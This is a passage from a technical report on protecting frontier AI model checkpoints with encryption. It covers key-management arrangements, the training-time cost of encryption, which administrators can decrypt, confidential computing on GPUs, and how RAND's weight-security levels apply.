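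If a region goes offline for days, the job needs both the checkpoint and a usable wrapping key elsewhere to restart. In March 2026, AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates was largely offline for more than a day, and Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) advised customers to recover from backups in other regions. A laboratory whose only wrapping key was in the UAE could not have decrypted such a backup during the outage.

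The third remedy is to recover from local copies of the training state. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, GPUs that restart after a failure fetch the state from healthy ones while those continue training, so they don't need to decrypt a stored checkpoint. This works when part of the cluster fails, but not when the entire job stops. Copies in memory or on local disks must also be readable without the KMS, which exposes them to anyone who controls those machines.

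If 8,192 processes all retry a failed request every second, they add to the overload that caused the failure. One process should make the request for the whole job and wait longer after each failed attempt, with some random variation in the delay.

### How much training time encryption costs

The Young–Daly approximation, a standard formula for choosing checkpoint intervals, puts the costs of saving and restarting together. Let d be the stall time per save, T the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction d/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so lost work takes up T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

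T = √(2dM), which gives a lost fraction of √(2d/M).

If each restart takes R, it adds R/M.

If each save stalls training for 60 seconds (d) and the job fails every 3 hours on average (M), the best interval between saves is 19 minutes and the loss is 10.5 percent of training time. If encryption cuts save speed by 10 percent, d rises to 67 seconds and the loss to 11.1 percent. Ten more seconds per restart add only 0.1 percentage points. An extra second of stall per save loses more than nine times as much time as an extra second per restart, because the job saves more than nine times as often as it fails.

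Three hours is a realistic value for M on a large cluster. Llama 3's run on 16,384 GPUs failed about that often, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). More recently, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or one every 2.6 hours with eight GPUs per server. They also report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, where the same rate per server would predict one about every 50 minutes, so very large clusters may fail more often than simple scaling suggests.

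The next table applies the formula to four clusters. The last column uses the 32 seconds that a case B node needs to decrypt its data when decryption doesn't overlap with reading.

| Cluster | M | Loss with d = 60 s | Loss with d = 67 s | Added by 32 s per restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's 60 nodes | 56.2 hours | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 1,024 servers at Meta's recent rate | 10.2 hours | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
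| Llama 3 | 3 hours | 10.5% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 GPUs at Meta | 18 minutes | 33% | 35% | 3% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures. At that scale, even a 10-minute restart without encryption leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, according to Salpekar and colleagues.

These losses are high because the formula counts a full minute of stall for every save. On 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 percent effective training time. With asynchronous saving, d is only the time taken to copy the checkpoint to main memory. If that takes 9 seconds and M is 3 hours, the loss falls to 4.1 percent. Encrypting in the background leaves d unchanged but completes each checkpoint seven seconds later, which adds less than 0.1 percent. Most of the loss from encryption then comes from the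 restart, which adds 0.3 percent if a node takes 32 seconds to decrypt. If the 116-second in-memory copy from the previous section happened at every restart, it would add another 1.1 percent.

A badly chosen checkpoint interval can waste more training time than encryption does. Lablup estimated that each save in the main phase of its run stalled training for about 18 seconds. The job saved every 133.5 minutes, but the formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The job lost 2.2 percent of its time at the interval it used and would have lost 1.3 percent at the best one. If encryption had slowed every save by 10 percent, that minimum would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

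## Who can decrypt the checkpoints

Anyone who can get both the stored files and a way to decrypt them has the model. The table gives the most direct way for each party to read a stored checkpoint, using four terms:

- Key: the party holds a key to the checkpoint or already has permission to use one.
- Policy: the party has no such permission but can obtain it by changing a policy.
- Passing: the party has no lasting key but sees readable data while someone else is using it.
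- No: the party gets only ciphertext, or nothing at all.

| | Provider-held keys | SSE-KMS | SSE-C | Client-side, cloud KMS | Client-side, own keys | Lustre (fscrypt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | Policy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud operator | Key | Key | Passing | Key | No | No |
| KMS administrator | No | Policy | Policy | Policy | Policy | Key |
| Root on a training node | Key | Key | Key | Key | Key | Key |
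| Another user on that node | No | No | No | No | No | Passing |
| The job's own account | Key | Key | Key | Key | Key | Key |
| Evaluation and serving systems | Key | Key | Key | Key | Key | Key |

The entries are deduced from each arrangement's design, not from tests. They apply when the administrators are different people with no access beyond their own roles, and when the cloud operator runs the storage and the cloud KMS but not the training nodes. In the SSE-C column, the laboratory wraps its keys with a KMS that the cloud operator doesn't control.

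### Storage, cloud and key administrators

If the provider holds the keys, a storage administrator can read any checkpoint by changing the service's access checks. Under the other arrangements, the administrator also needs either permission to use a KMS key or the key itself, and the storage system cannot provide either.

The "No" for SSE-KMS depends on the key's policy. AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning*, which covers a managed fine-tuning service, states that a key's default policy already lets roles in the same account use it. A storage administrator who can also assign permissions to roles could therefore gain access, and the entry would become "Policy".

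Someone who can't decrypt checkpoints may still be able to delete them. A storage administrator can do so under every arrangement. On Lustre, any user with the right file permissions can too, because deleting an encrypted file doesn't require its key, according to *documentation for client-side encryption* (Buisson, 2020).

The cloud operator has a usable key in three of the six columns. With provider-held keys and SSE-KMS, it runs both the storage and the key service. Its internal rules and hardware may stop employees from extracting a wrapping key, but its services can still use that key. Client-side encryption with a cloud KMS keeps readable data out of storage, but the operator stores the ciphertext with the wrapped data key and can unwrap that key in its KMS. If a laboratory instead uses separate companies for storage and the KMS, neither can decrypt the checkpoint alone. With SSE-C,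 the operator sees the key and the data during each request.

Many laboratories rent their GPUs from the same cloud operator that stores their checkpoints, which breaks one of the table's assumptions. The operator then controls the machine underneath the laboratory's operating system and could read its memory. The operator's two "No" entries therefore become at least "Passing", wherever the laboratory keeps its keys.

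A KMS administrator can usually edit the key's policy to let their own account unwrap data keys. They still need the ciphertext and the wrapped key from storage, so an administrator without storage permissions needs help from someone who has them. With provider-held keys, the customer has no such administrator. The Lustre entry is "Key" because whoever creates the master key has had direct access to it. If a KMS controls that key instead, the entry is "Policy".

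### Root, other users and the systems that load the model

Anyone with root on a training node can read the current weights from memory. They can also take the cloud credentials, data key or Lustre master key that the job uses to open stored checkpoints. The job's own account has the same access in normal operation.

The arrangements differ in how many older checkpoints an intruder in the training job can decrypt. If the job can request new data keys but not unwrap old ones, the intruder can read the current model but not its earlier versions. On Lustre, a single master key for the run decrypts every checkpoint. For SSE-KMS, AWS's example policy accepts key requests only if they come through S3. This stops someone who steals the job's credentials from calling the KMS directly, but it does little to protect the checkpoints because the thief can still download decrypted copies from S3.

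An ordinary user on the same node normally can't read another process's memory or credentials, which is why five of the columns are marked "No". That user could still read the checkpoint if an unencrypted copy were left on the local disk with careless file permissions. Lustre is the exception to the "No" entries because unlocking a directory unlocks it for the whole node.

Evaluation and serving systems run the model, so they need decrypted weights whichever encryption method is used. A KMS lets the laboratory limit that access to one run and withdraw it later. With SSE-C, the laboratory can't take back a key that someone has copied. On Lustre, the evaluation node needs the directory's master key, and that key also decrypts the optimizer state stored there.

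### The Lustre threat model

Lustre's encryption protects best against someone who copies the servers' drives once, and much less while the system is running. Buisson warns that after a node has unlocked a directory, encryption doesn't hide the files from other users of that node. Ordinary file permissions, access control lists and namespaces have to do that. The Linux kernel documentation contains the same warning about fscrypt in general.

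The developers chose this deliberately. Once the key is in the kernel, only the kernel's own code prevents a user from reading the data. An additional check for encrypted files would be more code of the same kind, and would largely duplicate Linux's existing permission checks. For training, the simplest precaution is to give each job whole nodes. If jobs must share a node, only the job's account should have access to its checkpoint directory.

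An attacker who can read the kernel's memory obtains every key in use at that moment. A job can reduce this risk by removing the master key when it finishes, which doesn't require root. The kernel then erases the master key and tries to lock the files again, but some material may remain:

- The keys of files that are still open stay in memory, so the job should close its files and end its processes first.
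- Programs may have their own copies of the master key, which the kernel can't erase.
- The kernel frees the memory that held decrypted data without overwriting it, so parts of a checkpoint may be recoverable. Linux has a setting that overwrites freed memory, but it slows the system.
- Keys may also remain in processor registers or in encryption hardware.

A node that passes from one team to another after each job could still contain parts of the previous team's checkpoint. Rebooting it between teams takes a few minutes and removes most of this risk.

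The Lustre servers never receive the keys, so an attacker on those servers can do more harm by changing the stored data than by reading it. If someone alters the file system while Lustre is offline and a user later works with it, fscrypt guarantees neither confidentiality nor authenticity, so the job has to check the encryption policy of its top directory before every run.

### The tenant demonstration

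In 2023, Whamcloud demonstrated that root privileges on a management node don't suffice to read an encrypted Lustre directory. Ihara, in *Secure Namespace Isolation in Lustre*, describes two organizations, called tenants, that share one file system and reach it from separate groups of virtual machines. Three kinds of administrator took part: a system administrator, a security administrator and an administrator for each tenant. The encryption part went as follows:

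1. The system administrator enabled the security administrator's account, which was otherwise locked.
2. On the management node, the security administrator created an encryption key protected by a passphrase, applied it to the tenant's directory and locked the directory.
3. The security administrator gave the key to the tenant's administrator, and the system administrator disabled the security account again.
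4. On the tenant's own machine, root tried to write a file and failed. After entering the passphrase, root could write a 1 MB file.
5. On the management node, the system administrator used root privileges to try to read a file in the tenant's directory. Linux refused because the key was not available.

The refusal supports the "No" for storage administrators only on nodes where the directory is locked. If someone had unlocked the directory on the management node, root there could have read the file.

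The security administrator had also created the key on that same management node. A dishonest system administrator with root access could have recorded the passphrase as it was typed, or read the master key from memory during setup. The security administrator still knows the passphrase after the security account is disabled. The system administrator also decides when that account is open, so the two roles are not fully independent.

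A tenant that doesn't trust the site could create the key on its own machine. In the demonstration, the tenants' machines had the role for managing file permissions but not the one for managing encryption, so the site would probably have to grant them the encryption role too. Both roles are part of a feature that Whamcloud developed for Lustre 2.16. Ihara reports that customers already use the demonstrated configuration in production.

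### Separating duties and watching the keys

The table's "No" entries for administrators hold only while different people manage the storage and the keys. In most organizations, someone, such as the owner of the cloud account, can assign both roles. That person's entry is "Policy" in nearly every column, so the laboratory should restrict the account to emergencies and raise an alert whenever anyone uses it.

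Changes to the key policy need a second person as well. RAND (2024) defines five security levels for protecting model weights, from defense against amateurs to defense against the most capable states. From level 3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass this rule. RAND counts configuration files that affect security as sensitive, which would include a key policy. At level 4, a change to the code that handles the weights must also wait, for example 24 hours, so that others have time to notice and block it.

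A laboratory can enforce this by keeping the policy in a code repository and allowing only an automated account to apply approved versions. Whoever administers that automation can bypass the rule, so they need the same supervision. The two-person rule and the waiting time should apply only to changes that widen access. One person should be able to withdraw access immediately, because a thief can copy a lot of data in 24 hours.

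#### Grants

AWS also lets one account give another account or an AWS service permission to use a key without editing the policy. This permission is called a grant. In the managed fine-tuning service that AWS describes, the person who starts a job creates a grant that lets the service encrypt and decrypt the job's checkpoints. If the job continues from an earlier one, a second grant lets the service decrypt the earlier job's checkpoint but not write to it. Both grants end automatically when the job finishes.

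Each grant works only with the label of the job it belongs to. If a laboratory's policy on who may create grants names a single job, the next job in the chain fails because it also needs a grant for its predecessor's checkpoint. AWS recommends a pattern that matches any job in the account. Someone who can start jobs there may then be able to continue from another team's checkpoint, unless the teams use separate keys or accounts.

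#### Unwrap logs

An audit log records who had a data key unwrapped, but not what they did with it. It is most useful when the laboratory knows which unwraps to expect. A run with one key per checkpoint and a failure every three hours should produce about eight unwraps a day for restarts, all by the same account. An unwrap by another account, or one for a checkpoint from three weeks ago, would be easy to spot.

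Server-side encryption makes the log much longer. The fine-tuning service doesn't cache data keys, so every S3 read or write requires a separate KMS call. If a case B run worked the same way, one restart from 512 objects would add at least 512 entries. Each entry includes the job's label, which helps separate expected entries from suspicious ones. Alerts should also cover new grants, which AWS logs as separate events.

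People must not be able to edit the log that records their actions. RAND recommends an append-only log from level 2 and hardware that enforces this from level 4.

#### External key managers and legal demands

An external key manager keeps the wrapping key outside the cloud provider, for example in the laboratory's own HSM. The laboratory can then cut off access without the provider's help, and it gets a log that the provider can't alter. With server-side encryption, the protection is limited because the storage service still receives the unwrapped data key and the readable checkpoint. The provider's entry in the table changes from "Key" to "Passing".

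Client-side encryption can also expose the data key to the cloud provider. If the cloud KMS generates the key and uses the external manager only to wrap it, the provider briefly has the unencrypted key. To avoid this, the job has to generate the data key itself and call the laboratory's key manager directly, which also avoids the low request limits that cloud providers set for external keys.

Whether a provider can decrypt also determines what a court can obtain from it. In the United States, section 2713 of Title 18, which Congress added with the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires providers to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, even if they store it abroad. A provider with a usable key could hand over a readable checkpoint, but if it had only ciphertext, the authorities would have to demand the key from the laboratory. Under the act,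 the government's agreements with other countries can't require providers to be able to decrypt data.

### Releasing keys only to machines that prove their software

None of the measures so far depends on the type of processor, so they all work on GPU nodes, but they leave the "Key" entry for root unchanged. Removing that entry requires confidential computing. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference uses an industry consortium's definition of the term, which is protecting data during processing by computing in an attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read. Attestation is proof, signed by the hardware, of which software is running there.

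A KMS can use attestation to decide which machines receive a data key:

1. When the machine starts, the processor calculates hashes of its firmware and software.
2. The TEE generates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a report that contains the hashes and the public key.
3. The KMS, or a separate verification service, checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
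4. If they match, the KMS encrypts the data key with the public key from the report, so only that TEE can open it.

A stolen password or cloud credential is then no longer enough to decrypt a checkpoint. But anyone who can edit the list of approved software has much the same power as a KMS administrator, because they can approve a program that copies the weights. Training code changes often, so people will edit this list often. The hashes show only which software is running. If the approved software has a security flaw or lets root log in to the TEE, the keys are still exposed.

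#### The state of GPU hardware in 2026

GPUs in 2026 only partly support confidential computing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level, published in March, reports that support varies among commercial accelerators. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the node's CPU rather than on the accelerator itself. A KMS that releases keys to such a node has to check both processors, and the laboratory has to trust both manufacturers.

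Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. In 2024, RAND required protection against these attacks for level 4 and noted that GPUs lacked it. Confidential computing can therefore make it harder for a cloud operator's software and remote staff to read the weights, but a laboratory still has to trust anyone with physical access to the machines.

Another gap is that even if the hardware runs only approved operations, a compromised host could combine several harmless ones to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. The firmware could allow operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design that also removes the CPU from the parts users have to trust. Or the laboratory could merge operations into larger programs and check each program for leaks, which takes more engineering but requires no help from the manufacturer.

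Training is harder to protect than inference. RAND's level 4 describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) that generates its own encryption key, never releases it, and runs approved code that outputs only the model's answers. A training job can't follow these requirements literally, because it has to output the weights to save a checkpoint. Its approved code would have to encrypt the weights before outputting them, and other machines would have to be able to obtain the key after a crash.

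The draft standard describes hardware that could do this. Each accelerator has a protected key store that the host can't read. The accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and encrypts everything again before restoring access. Root on the training node would then see only ciphertext, so its entry in the table would change to "No". Checkpoint software would have to change substantially, because the training job or the Lustre client currently encrypts on the CPU. The accelerators would take over that work, at about 0.46 GB/s each in case B.

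Such hardware takes years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to approach manufacturers during chip design. They also want laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

### Copies outside the encrypted storage

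An access table for the stored checkpoint is of little use if a readable copy exists elsewhere. The next table lists common copies of the 1-trillion-parameter example model. The sizes and times are calculated, and the last column assumes a thief can transfer 1 GB/s.

| Copy | Size | Who can read it if nobody encrypts it | Time to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica in the memory of neighbouring nodes | 14 TB | Root on those nodes | 3.9 hours |
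| Checkpoint on the nodes' local disks | 14 TB | Root, and other users if file permissions allow | 3.9 hours |
| 16-bit weights for an evaluation team | 2 TB | Everyone with access to the team's storage | 33 minutes |
| 4-bit weights for serving | 0.5 TB | Everyone with access to the serving system's storage | 8 minutes |

The replicas in memory and on local disks are as large as the checkpoint, but they last only until the next save or the end of the job. Each node usually holds only a part, so a thief has to reach many nodes to copy the whole checkpoint. If the job writes its local copies unencrypted, it should delete them when it ends, and the laboratory should destroy or encrypt the disks before they leave the building.

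Evaluation and serving copies are a greater risk because they are smaller, complete and often long-lived. A 4-bit export is one twenty-eighth the size of the checkpoint, and RAND notes that models at this precision still perform decently. A thief who could reach both would probably take the export. It needs at least as much protection as the checkpoint, including its own data key that only the serving system has KMS permission to decrypt.

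The laboratory can also lose control over who can decrypt a checkpoint when someone copies it. If an evaluation team decrypts a checkpoint, converts it and saves the result in its own bucket with provider-held keys, revoking the team's access to the original wrapping key or destroying that key has no effect on the new copy. The conversion program should therefore encrypt its output before saving it, using a wrapping key that belongs to the same run.

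Even complete rules depend on the laboratory knowing where the copies are. At level 2, RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies if the laboratory regularly searches its network for copies that break the rules. At level 3, the weights exist only in a few centrally managed places. Every full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and no more than 20 people can make one. People can't approve every checkpoint when a training run saves one every few minutes, so the laboratory would have to approve the checkpoint storage as one of those places and restrict every copy that leaves it.

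Limits on outgoing data protect against copies that nobody has noticed. For level 4, RAND suggests that all the connections out of a protected area should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the example model's 16-bit weights, that is 100 GB a year. One 14 TB checkpoint is 140 times as much, so the checkpoint storage has to be inside the protected area with the GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the same kind of limit and require encrypted physical media for larger transfers, so an off-site backup of a checkpoint would travel on encrypted drives.

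### What RAND recommended and what laboratories have published

RAND's researchers based their five levels on the literature and on interviews with experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. The table lists the recommendations that bear most directly on checkpoint encryption. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Encryption and keys |
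|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks |
| 2 | Professional criminals without a specific target | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a key management system that requires authentication |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Separate machines for weights and keys, and no access to the weights for third-party services |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, with keys that never leave the TEE |
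| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key |

SSE-KMS with a carefully written policy probably meets the encryption requirement of level 2. It is hard to reconcile with level 3, because the provider's storage service handles the weights in readable form. But RAND allows cloud storage at level 3 on a network reserved for sensitive data, so some of its experts may have been more lenient. Client-side encryption with the laboratory's own keys fits level 3 much better.

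The level 5 rule conflicts with advice on keeping a run restartable, because it forbids alternative access such as a backup of the HSM or a second wrapping key in another region. If a laboratory follows the rule strictly, losing one key could destroy months of training. Using several wrapping keys during the run would limit the loss, since a checkpoint a few hours older would still be readable.

RAND reports that experts largely agreed on its recommendations for security levels 1 and 2, which cover ordinary encryption and key management, and on the importance of confidential computing. They disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights and whether limits on outgoing data are practical. In 2024, RAND considered security level 5 unachievable.

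RAND still uses these levels, and in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) build on them to create a second set for protecting research ideas. They consider weights easier to protect than ideas because a laboratory can keep weights on a few secured servers. They add that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a stolen checkpoint may help a competitor improve its own models.

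Laboratories have published less about their keys. The draft SL5 standard is the clearest sign of what their security staff consider necessary. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being listed doesn't mean they endorse the whole text. The draft requires two people to authorize critical operations on protected models and requires the accelerators' keys to be kept in hardware-protected storage. These are goals for 2028 or 2029, so they don't indicate how any laboratory encrypts its checkpoints today. Anthropic's paper concerns inference on finished models. Neither document shows who can unwrap a data key during a training run at a frontier laboratory.
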